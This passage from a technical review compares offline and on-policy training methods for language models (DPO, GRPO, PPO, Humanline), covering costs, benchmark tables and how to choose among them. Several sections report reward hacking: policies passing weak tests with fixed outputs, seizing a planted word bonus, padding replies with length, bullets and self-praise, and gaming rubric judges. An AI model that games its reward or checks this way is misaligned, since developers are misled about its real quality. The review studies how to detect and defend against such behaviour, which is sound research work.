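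| GRPO | Fresh | Correct and incorrect | 44.38 | 65.05 | 80.54 |

GRPO led DPO by 23.27 points at 1.5 billion parameters, 9.17 at 7 billion and 6.65 at 14 billion. The smallest model did better with online rejection sampling, which trains on fresh responses but discards incorrect ones, than with DPO, which trains on stored pairs. Fresh responses therefore mattered more than incorrect ones for that model, but the two larger models did better with DPO.

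### Why DPO collapsed on the smallest model

After DPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored below random guessing because it often kept writing without giving an answer. Only 43% of its outputs ended in a readable choice, and the accuracy score counts the rest as wrong. Among the readable outputs, about 49% were correct, compared with about 45% for GRPO. DPO therefore seems to have damaged the model's ability to finish with an answer much more than its ability to choose the right one, although the readable outputs may have been the easier cases.

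The larger models trained on the same pairs gave readable answers 94% and 99% of the time, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues attribute the small model's failures to its limited capacity. The training method probably contributed too. GRPO penalises a response without a readable answer by −1, so the policy learns from the failure as soon as it appears. DPO provides no such signal when the policy stops finishing its responses. Taking the majority answer from eight attempts brought the DPO model almost level with semi-online GRPO, mainly because eight attempts were more likely to include at least one that finished.

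### Where the gap closed and where it didn't

On the hard comparisons, DPO and GRPO scored almost the same for the larger models. DPO scored 51.20% and GRPO 53.11% at 7 billion parameters, and DPO scored 67.58% and GRPO 66.84% at 14 billion. The 95% intervals are about ±0.7 points. Longer reasoning helped much more on these lists than fresh responses did.

GRPO's lead at 14 billion parameters came from the other test sets, especially the one with misleading claims, where GRPO scored 83.67% and DPO scored 71.06%. GRPO was also better at ranking all the programs in a list, which matters if the model will be used as a reward model.

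The difference was small in practice. Each trained model chose among 16 generated programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Random choice solved 15.63% of the problems, and a perfect judge would have solved 26.16%. The 14-billion-parameter DPO model reached 23.79% and the GRPO model 24.83%, with an uncertainty of about 2.6 points on each. A developer who only needs a model to pick the best of several programs may not notice which method trained it.

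### What the extra accuracy cost

The cost figures assume $10.60 per hour for each H200 GPU, and DPO's include building the dataset. The researchers also ran GRPO with shorter limits on its reasoning during training. Each cell gives average accuracy and cost per update:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.1%, $5.95 | 55.9%, $6.40 | 73.9%, $7.09 |
| GRPO, up to 4,096 tokens | 37.8%, $1.21 | 51.3%, $3.56 | 62.7%, $8.56 |
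| GRPO, up to 8,192 tokens | 42.6%, $2.49 | 56.8%, $7.18 | 68.9%, $14.90 |
| GRPO, up to 16,384 tokens | 44.4%, $7.81 | 65.1%, $15.10 | 80.5%, $36.99 |

Over 781 updates, the best 14-billion-parameter GRPO run cost about $28,900 and the DPO run about $5,500. Limiting responses to 8,192 tokens made GRPO cheaper, but at this size it still cost twice as much as DPO and scored 5 points lower. For the smallest model, even the cheapest GRPO run did far better than DPO and cost a fifth as much.

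DPO's cost hardly changes with model size, so most of it must come from the dataset, which all three models shared. If training cost is proportional to model size, the dataset accounts for about $5.80 of each figure, or roughly $4,500 in total. Trying another DPO setting at 14 billion parameters with the same dataset would then cost only about $1,000.

The fivefold difference in compute may not hold for other systems. Sampling 100 responses to each of 50,000 prompts gives 5 million responses, while a GRPO run generated only about 800,000. GRPO also had to train on all of its responses, which accounts for some of the difference, but its generation still appears to have been much less efficient. Faster generation, such as Olmo 3's developers built, would narrow the gap.

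### The disagreement over semi-online training

Semi-online GRPO did no better than DPO at 7 billion parameters and only 1.4 points better at 14 billion, where it cost $31.14 per update. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that it isn't worth using at these sizes. Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where refreshing the responses every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them every update.

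*Aletheia* attributes the disagreement to the earlier study's use of the original GRPO recipe and of a model that did not write long reasoning. The difference in semi-online methods seems at least as important. Lanchantin and colleagues tested DPO, whereas *Aletheia* tested GRPO with one probability ratio per response and much tighter clipping than in its fully online version. *Aletheia*'s comparison of the two versions therefore changed the loss as well as the age of the responses. Tian and colleagues kept nearly all of GRPO's accuracy with far older responses after adapting the loss, so the poor result in *Aletheia* is weak evidence against semi-online training in general.

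Each *Aletheia* result comes from a single run. *Aletheia* repeated the main comparison on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, where GRPO again scored highest at 76.1%, followed by online rejection sampling at 70.7% and DPO just behind. Fresh responses therefore helped in both model families, but the evidence that the benefit shrinks with size comes from only one.

### A research agent trained offline

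Offline training is most attractive when each response uses paid or slow tools. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions by searching the web. In a trial of GRPO, 50 updates cost about $350 in search fees and took 20 to 30 minutes each. At the quoted price of $1 per 1,000 searches, each update used about 7,000 searches.

OffSeeker was trained with supervised fine-tuning on 33,000 demonstrations and then with DPO. To collect the preference data, the fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and a language model scored the attempts for logic, factual correctness and overall quality. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 pairs after filtering. Although the questions have reference answers, the preference labels came from the language model's scores, not from a program that checked the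 answers.

The table compares OffSeeker with WebExplorer, an agent of the same size whose developers used online reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, supervised | OffSeeker, DPO | WebExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
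| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO improved every score, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, and each agent leads on three benchmarks. But the agents learned from different data, and most of OffSeeker's performance came from its supervised stage. Zhou and colleagues also list before-and-after results for other agents, which are a better guide to what online training adds. It raised the scores of the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 by 7 to 16 points, but changed those of the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive by between −0.6 and +3.0. Offline training can therefore produce a competitive small agent, but it may miss large gains that online training would bring.

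*OffSeeker* lists the search fees for offline training as zero, but this excludes the cost of collecting the data on the live web. The generated questions needed an average of 11.2 tool calls each, so 33,000 demonstrations would require about 370,000 calls. If every call were a search, the total would cost about as much as the 50-update GRPO trial. However, the data can be reused, and training WebExplorer cost an estimated $2,918 or more in search fees.

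### Learning from one fixed pool of scored answers

A developer with a verifier can also train offline on groups of scored responses instead of pairs. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested this on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. The starting model generated all the responses, in groups of eight that each contained both right and wrong answers. Each method then trained the model for 400 updates on the same 102,400 responses, using each one once.

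Their method, GGPO, starts from the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective. For the optimal policy, the reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. GGPO measures how far a group of *G* responses is from that condition:

$$R_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid x)},\qquad L=\beta\log\Big(\frac{1}{G}\sum_i e^{R_i/\beta}\Big)-\frac{1}{G}\sum_i R_i$$

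The loss can use responses from any model without importance weights. It is zero only when all the adjusted rewards R_i are equal. The developers set β to 0.01, so the log-ratio of a correct answer has to exceed that of a wrong one by 100 before their adjusted rewards match. In practice, the loss keeps pushing the two log-ratios apart.

These are accuracies on the MATH-500 benchmark, averaged over three runs:

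| Updates | GRPO | GRPO with corrected clipping | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.96 | 32.96 | 32.96 |
| 80 | 37.63 | 54.58 | 54.83 |
| 160 | 38.36 | 57.93 | 59.31 |
| 240 | 38.93 | 58.28 | 59.79 |
| 320 | 39.79 | 54.51 | 55.83 |
| 400 | 39.64 | 42.71 | 48.31 |

Ordinary GRPO learned little because its clip compares the policy with the model that generated the response pool, and offline training adds no new responses to reset that comparison. The corrected version instead clips relative to a copy of the policy that is refreshed every 8 updates, and weights each token to account for the difference between that copy and the original model. It came within 2 points of GGPO's best score, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the new loss.

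Both methods that moved far from the starting model got worse after 240 updates. GGPO lost 11 points by the end. By update 160, its policy had changed so much that 2,048 stored responses had an effective sample size of about 2. Evaluating only the final checkpoint would have hidden almost half of the improvement, so a developer who trains this way should test the model often on separate problems and keep the best checkpoint.

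Refreshing the responses made the gains last. GGPO reached 72.43% on MATH-500 after 8,000 updates, with responses refreshed every 8 updates. That run was 20 times as long, so refreshing may not be the only reason for the higher score. Refreshing every 128 updates gave almost the same average over five benchmarks as refreshing every 8 (46.39% against 46.58%). As in Tian and colleagues' experiments, occasional refreshes were enough when the loss suited old data.

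### When the check is wrong

Training can amplify some verifier errors. The effects on each method described here are inferred from how the method uses scores, not from a direct experimental comparison.

**Weak tests** accept wrong programs. *Aletheia* used only problems whose tests accepted more than 90% of correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of incorrect ones. Even that standard can be too low for hard problems. Suppose both rates are 90% and the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. The tests then accept a correct answer in 4.5% of attempts and a wrong answer in 9.5%, so about two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. If the policy solves the problem half the time, a tenth of the accepted answers are wrong.

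The typical sign is that reward rises while accuracy on separate problems stalls or falls. Verma's (2026) practitioners' guide, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which this went on for 1,302 steps. Verma advises checking the parts of the reward first, then looking at what the model is doing.

On-policy training is more vulnerable to weak tests because the policy can discover a flaw and exploit it increasingly often. Suppose none of the policy's programs solves the problem, but 2% print a fixed output that happens to pass. About 15% of groups of 8 contain such a program, usually just one, which gets an advantage of +0.875 while each of the others gets −0.125. The trick then becomes more common in later groups. In a fixed dataset its frequency stays the same, although DPO can still learn it from the pairs that contain it. If the developer finds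 the flaw, running better tests on the stored responses takes little time. An on-policy run may have to restart from an earlier checkpoint, but it will start penalising the trick once the tests are fixed.

If a reference answer is wrong, the checker rejects correct responses. Suppose the true answer is 14 but the answer key has 12. If the policy always answers 14, every response scores zero and GRPO wastes the computation. If one response in a group of eight says 12, GRPO reinforces it and makes the other seven less likely. In offline training, a prompt with no accepted response yields no preference pair and is dropped before training, but a single 12 is enough to create a pair that prefers the wrong answer. A developer can find many of these errors by looking for prompts on which several strong models agree with each other but not with the key.

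If the reward is zero on nearly every prompt, the fault is more likely in the code that extracts the answer from the response. Verma lists that code among the first things to check, along with the reward for correct formatting.

A right answer reached by bad reasoning passes even a perfect answer key. In *Aletheia*, a judge chooses from lists of two to five programs, so a guess is right 32% of the time, compared with 50% if every list had two. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter judge on pairs and another on longer lists, then tested both on pairs. The judge trained on lists scored 80.0% and the one trained on pairs scored 77.2%, which suggests that making lucky guesses rarer improves the training signal.

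Fresh sampling reduces the harm from lucky guesses. A guess that succeeds once will usually fail when the policy tries it again, so its average advantage is negative as long as sounder reasoning succeeds more often. A stored lucky guess keeps its label for the whole run, but DPO still favours sound solutions over guesses on average. Suppose half of the stored responses are guesses that succeed 32% of the time and the other half are sound solutions that succeed 80% of the time. Guesses then make up 29% of the chosen responses and 77% of the rejected ones. Neither method can correct faulty reasoning that reliably reaches the right answer. Finding such reasoning requires reading a sample of the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, or testing the model on altered problems.

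### A rule for choosing

The first thing to check is the policy's starting success rate, because a low rate can rule out both methods. A developer can measure it by sampling eight or more responses to each of a few hundred prompts. If the policy succeeds about 1% of the time or less, its own samples will produce few useful groups or pairs, and it needs easier problems or another model's solutions first. If it succeeds on some attempts at many of the prompts, the samples can provide a training signal for both methods. The same samples show how many responses end in a readable answer. If a small model often fails to finish, that is a reason to prefer GRPO.

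For models of 1 or 2 billion parameters, GRPO should be the default, with a short response limit if money is tight. Around 7 billion, DPO and a GRPO run of similar cost scored about the same in *Aletheia*, so GRPO is worth choosing when the budget allows full-length responses. At 14 billion and above, DPO is a sensible first step if a full-length GRPO run is too expensive. Size alone is not a reason to stop at DPO, because PPO helped the 34-billion-parameter model most in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter chat model made large gains in mathematics from reinforcement learning after DPO.

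Response length often determines how much on-policy training fits the budget. If answers take a few hundred tokens and checking them takes seconds, on-policy training is practical from the start. If answers take 10,000 tokens or many tool calls, a developer should begin with stored responses and use the remaining budget to refresh them a few times or run a final on-policy stage. Cutting responses short to fit fresh ones into the budget makes sense only if the task can be solved in the shorter length.

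## Which method suits tasks judged by preference

No program can check whether a reply is tactful, well written or harmless, so on-policy training relies on a reward model or a judge model. The scores from these models become less reliable as the policy's responses change. The choice between on-policy and offline training therefore depends first on how accurately the available model can score the responses the policy will write.

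### Reward over-optimisation

Raheja and Pochhi describe what typically happens when a policy is trained against a reward model. As the policy moves away from the reference model, its score from the reward model keeps rising, but its true quality rises, peaks and then falls.

Gao and colleagues (2023) measured this effect with a large reward model in place of human judges. They used it to label data for smaller reward models, trained policies against the smaller models, and then scored those policies with the large one. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true gain from reinforcement learning followed this curve:

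$$R_{\text{true}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, the true gain peaks at 1.36, at a KL divergence of about 7.4. It falls back to zero at a divergence of about 55, even though the smaller reward model still gives the policy a high score.

Language models acting as judges have the same weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with ordinary judges earned rising rewards from those judges, while their scores from a separate gold-standard judge started to fall. Judges that reason before scoring worked better. Training with one of them produced an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that outscored several frontier models on two parts of the Arena-Hard chat benchmark. Such a small model is unlikely to write better in general, so its score may partly reflect habits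 that model judges overrate.

DPO-type methods also over-optimise, although they have no separate reward model. Tang and colleagues saw quality rise and then fall with both offline and online IPO, because the reward implied by the loss has its own errors. However, as with weak tests, a flawed scorer does more harm in on-policy training, where the policy can generate outputs that the scorer overrates and then be trained towards them.

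### Signs that a policy is exploiting its scorer

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, planted a flaw to see how quickly a policy would find it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on chat with a reward model, and added half a standard deviation to the reward of any response containing the word "absolutely". One version of the policy answered directly, and the other wrote out its reasoning first. The table shows how many responses contained the word:

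| Training step | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

After 40 steps, the version that answered directly still showed no sign of the problem. If 3% of responses contain the word, about one in five groups of 8 responses includes it, so the policy had regular chances to learn the trick.

With the unmodified reward model, GRPO instead made responses about 170 words longer on average and added 3 to 7 bullet points to each. The share of responses that closed by inviting another question rose by 18 to 23 percentage points, and the share that included praise for the response itself rose by 11 to 22 points.

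Rising length is only a warning sign of length exploitation, because longer responses can be better. Raheja and Pochhi attribute length exploitation to a biased reward model combined with too little regularisation. Measures that move in opposite directions are stronger evidence. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the reasoning run with ArmoRM, a weaker reward model. Judged by AlpacaEval 2.0 alone, the run would have looked successful, since the score rose from 29.7 after supervised training to 43.3. But the score fell from −1.6 to −5.9 on WildBench, where the judge follows a checked rubric for each prompt, and a creative-writing score fell from 75.1 to 63.3.

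### DPO, PPO and GRPO on open-ended chat

The main experiment in the same study compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on four models, the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Bhaskar and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on about 6,000 responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained it on about 7,500 real user prompts, with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the scorer. The table gives the average of WildBench, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard 2.0 for the versions that reason first:

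| Starting model | Supervised | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 25.7 | 29.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.4 | 30.1 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.1 | 26.9 | 34.3 | 39.2 |

GRPO scored 9 to 14 points higher than DPO, and the gap was similar in the versions that answered directly. Bhaskar and colleagues describe their DPO as on-policy, but the initial model wrote all the responses before DPO began, so the training was offline and the experiment compares fixed data with fresh samples.

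GRPO trains on fresh responses, but it also uses a different loss from DPO, and the researchers who compared the two did not tune the settings extensively. Fresh responses probably still explain much of GRPO's lead, because Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar or larger gap on chat between offline and online DPO, which use the same loss.

The gap was larger for Llama when training started from the base model without a supervised stage. DPO raised its chat average from −28.7 to −21.1, while GRPO raised it to 15.6. A base model writes few good replies, so its own samples give DPO little to learn from. PPO also samples fresh replies during training, but it raised the Qwen base model's score only from −20.8 to −19.4, while GRPO raised it to 29.0.

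The reward model made more difference than the algorithm. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with GRPO, the chat average was 39.0 with a newer Skywork reward model and 14.8 with ArmoRM. This 24-point gap is larger than the 14-point gap between GRPO and DPO with the original Skywork model. GRPO with ArmoRM also scored lower than DPO with the original Skywork model. A developer with a poor reward model should therefore look for a better one before switching to on-policy training.

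The chat averages also hide a cost in following precise instructions, such as not using commas, which IFEval measures:

| Starting model | Supervised | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0 | 45.1 | 43.4 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.4 | 57.1 | 50.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.3 | 69.3 | 54.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.4 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 60.1 |

GRPO lowered the score by 6 to 20 points. DPO lowered it by 11 points on one model and changed it by 3 points or less on the others. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward model, which does not reliably detect whether a response follows such instructions.

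Adding prompts that a verifier can score may help. The researchers tried this by training on equal numbers of chat and mathematics prompts, with the same number of updates. Llama-3.1-8B then scored 24.0 on MATH-500, compared with 19.4 after chat training alone. It kept most of its WildBench gain but less than half of its AlpacaEval gain. The researchers did not report whether the mixture also protected IFEval scores.

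Generating responses for this kind of training takes relatively little compute. The Llama model used about 260 reasoning tokens per response, compared with more than 10,000 tokens for Olmo 3's reasoning responses.

### Changing the loss instead of the data

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, argue that offline data can match on-policy training if the loss changes. Their theory comes from behavioural economics, where prospect theory describes how people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. They prove that the clipped term in PPO and GRPO is a special case of a sampling rule that imitates this bias. Their method, Humanline, makes two changes to DPO, KTO or GRPO:

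- Just before an update, the software copies the current policy into the reference model. In the chat experiments it did this at every update, so the reference model was always one update behind.
- The software limits each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

When the reference model is only one update old, the log-ratios stay small, so DPO keeps giving each pair nearly the same weight as at the start. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model, but matching online training also required the clip.

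Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Each cell gives the win rate corrected for response length, followed by the uncorrected rate in brackets:

| Loss | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

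Offline training with Humanline matched online training when scores were corrected for response length. Without the correction, online training still led by 3 points with DPO and 5 with KTO. The correction made a larger difference for Gemma 2 27B with DPO, where Humanline scored 67.5 and online training 66.5 with it, but 61.4 and 74.2 without it. Whether Humanline closes the gap therefore depends on how much of the preference for longer responses is bias rather than a reflection of better answers.

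The source of the offline responses also limits the claim. In the main test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated them, so they matched the policy at the start of training. Responses from Gemma 2 9B worked about as well for the Llama model. But the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with Humanline on Llama's responses reached only 56.3, 10 points below online DPO.

The online runs used new responses every 32 updates, the interval that Liu and colleagues found worked best. Their online GRPO kept only the best and worst of eight responses. This made the amount of training data comparable but, as they acknowledge, did not use GRPO's full potential. ArmoRM, the weakest of the three reward models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested, labelled the data in every condition, so a stronger reward model might have given online training a larger lead.

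Offline GRPO with Humanline's two changes ran more than six times as fast as online GRPO, though it took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO. In mathematics, the changes also let Liu and colleagues sample responses 64 times less often with the same final accuracy on MATH-500.

Before using this method, a developer can compute the average log-probability of the stored responses under the starting model. Training on the quarter of the data with the lowest values gave clearly worse results. The reference model changes during training, so caching its log-probabilities no longer works, and the loss no longer measures how far the policy has moved from the original model. The developer therefore needs to check for drift separately.

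### A scorer that worked only on stored responses

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, show that a scorer can be useful on fixed data and fail on fresh samples. They trained small models, such as a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 30% of the human labels in a preference dataset. The small model then labelled the remaining pairs for a larger one. It agreed with people on only about 63% of pairs, so the researchers weighted each pair in the DPO loss by the small model's confidence:

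$$C=2\,\sigma(s_w-s_l)-1$$

Here s_w and s_l are its scores for the responses it ranks higher and lower, respectively. A gap of 2 gives a weight of 0.76, while a gap of 0.2 gives 0.10.

This method was tested on dialogue data about helpfulness and harmlessness. A separate reward model scored a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the method above its supervised version on 75.2% of prompts, compared with 72.7% for DPO on all the human labels. With a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, DPO did better, at 71.9% against 69.9%.

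In a further test, Afzali and colleagues used the small model to score fresh responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model during online DPO. They also ran online DPO with a dedicated reward model of about the same size as the small annotator. A score of 50% means no improvement on the supervised model:

| Scorer and responses | Dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Small annotator, stored responses | 61.3% | 56.6% |
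| Small annotator, fresh responses | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Dedicated reward model, fresh responses | 85.3% | 66.9% |

Elsewhere, the same paper gives different figures for this student on stored responses, 73.3% and 62.7%, without explaining the difference. With those figures, fresh responses scored by the small annotator still come last and the dedicated reward model still comes first.

The result is therefore evidence against using an unsuitable scorer, not fresh samples. Both scorers had about 0.5 billion parameters, so size does not explain the failure. The small annotator had learned only from the dataset's own pairs. When Afzali and colleagues plotted vector representations of the texts, the policy's new responses lay in a different region from the dataset's responses. However, the dedicated reward model's lead may be inflated, because another learned reward model did the final scoring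 and the two may share preferences.

The labels used to train a scorer also affect which qualities it rewards. When 80% of the small annotator's training pairs concerned helpfulness, a 7-billion-parameter student scored 67.1% on helpfulness and 56.1% on harmlessness. With an even split, the scores were 63.6% and 60.5%. A developer who needs both qualities should check them separately, because an average can hide a loss in one.

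### Rubrics and written principles

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrower ones. For a reply to a bereaved customer, the criteria might be that it expresses sympathy, answers the question about a refund, avoids selling anything and stays under 150 words. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

$$r=\frac{\sum_k w_k c_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

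Here c_k is 1 if the response meets criterion *k* and 0 otherwise, and w_k is the criterion's weight. A program can check the word limit, and a judge can probably decide whether the reply mentions a refund more reliably than it can rate the reply's overall quality. Rubrics therefore make subjective tasks easier to check, but some criteria still depend on taste.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the use of rubrics to Constitutional AI, which uses one fixed set of written principles for every task. More recent systems use a separate rubric for each prompt, in fields such as medicine, science and instruction following.

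In 2025, Bhaskar and colleagues evaluated a published 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with checklist rewards and found only a modest gain. It averaged 32.1 across three chat benchmarks and a creative-writing test, compared with 29.8 for the model it started from. Their own model, trained from the same starting point with a reward model, averaged 48.3. But that model had already reached 33.6 after supervised training on Gemini's responses, so the comparison does not show that reward models are better than checklists.

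Policies can exploit rubrics too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* cites work in which models fooled the judge by adding long evaluations of their own answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites policies that met a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their responses fell. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment where the judge has a known bias, so researchers can see when exploitation begins and compare biases by how easily a policy discovers them and how much reward it can gain from them.

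A policy might exploit a rubric with a fixed template, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy a criterion about organisation. Developers have several possible defences. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template earns rewards less reliably.

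Removing criteria at random may achieve little. Suppose a template meets 3 of 10 equally weighted criteria, the software removes half of the criteria at random, and the reward is the share of remaining criteria met. The template's average score is still 30%, because the criteria it meets count for more whenever they remain. Any benefit then has to come from the added noise or from how the algorithm normalises the scores.

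Developers who use a rubric can also train offline by having the judge score stored responses once, then using the scores to build preference pairs for DPO. This gives up the benefit of fresh samples, but it also prevents the policy from gradually learning to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### How far to trust the evaluations

Most studies comparing these methods on chat use a language model or a reward model as the final judge. If that judge shares a bias with the scorer used in training, a model that learns to exploit the bias will appear to have improved. AlpacaEval's length correction removes only one known bias. Chat benchmarks can also miss traits such as the sycophancy that Olmo 3 acquired from its preference pairs.

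Bhaskar and colleagues ran a small blind test with human judges on 50 WildBench prompts. The judges preferred the GRPO model that reasons first to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in 60% of comparisons. They preferred Llama to the GRPO model that answers directly, also in 60% of comparisons, although the automatic judge had scored that GRPO model much higher than Llama on WildBench (33.2 against 16.3).

This reversal could reflect judge bias. But with only 50 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so even the direction of the human preference is uncertain. The test also left out DPO, so it gives no human evidence that GRPO's lead over DPO is real.

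*Rubric Dropout* describes a useful check for any run. At regular intervals, the training judge and a stronger judge score the same responses, and a growing gap suggests that the policy is exploiting the training judge. A small gap is less informative because the two judges may share a bias, so the developer still needs some human comparisons between the current policy and an earlier checkpoint. If the true win rate is 60%, 100 comparisons are barely enough to distinguish it from an even split, while 400 give a margin of error of about 5 points.

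### A rule for choosing by judge, labels and drift

The first step is to test the scorer on the policy's own responses. A developer can sample a few hundred pairs from the current policy, ask people which response in each pair is better, and measure how often the scorer agrees. Accuracy on an existing preference dataset can't replace this test, because the small annotator in Afzali and colleagues' study was useful on that kind of data but failed on new responses.

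If the scorer agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, on-policy training should give the better chat model. GRPO and online DPO with new responses every five or ten updates are both reasonable choices. The developer should repeat the agreement test as the policy changes, and keep the checkpoint rated best by a separate judge and by people, even if another checkpoint gets a higher reward from the training scorer.

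If the scorer does little better than chance on new responses, offline training is safer. DPO suits a team with many preference pairs, and KTO suits one that only has responses rated good or bad. Humanline is worth trying when the stored responses are likely under the starting model and generating new ones is too expensive. If there is money for more labels, it is best spent on labelling the policy's own responses, which can improve the scorer and serve as new training pairs.

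This choice may change depending on how much drift is acceptable in the product. A model for writing fiction can tolerate some loss of precision in following instructions, but an assistant that has to return answers in an exact format cannot. For the assistant, it is better to start with DPO and then add a short on-policy stage that includes prompts whose answers a verifier can check. The developer should set a minimum score on IFEval or a similar test before training, and stop if the policy falls below it, even if its chat scores are still rising.
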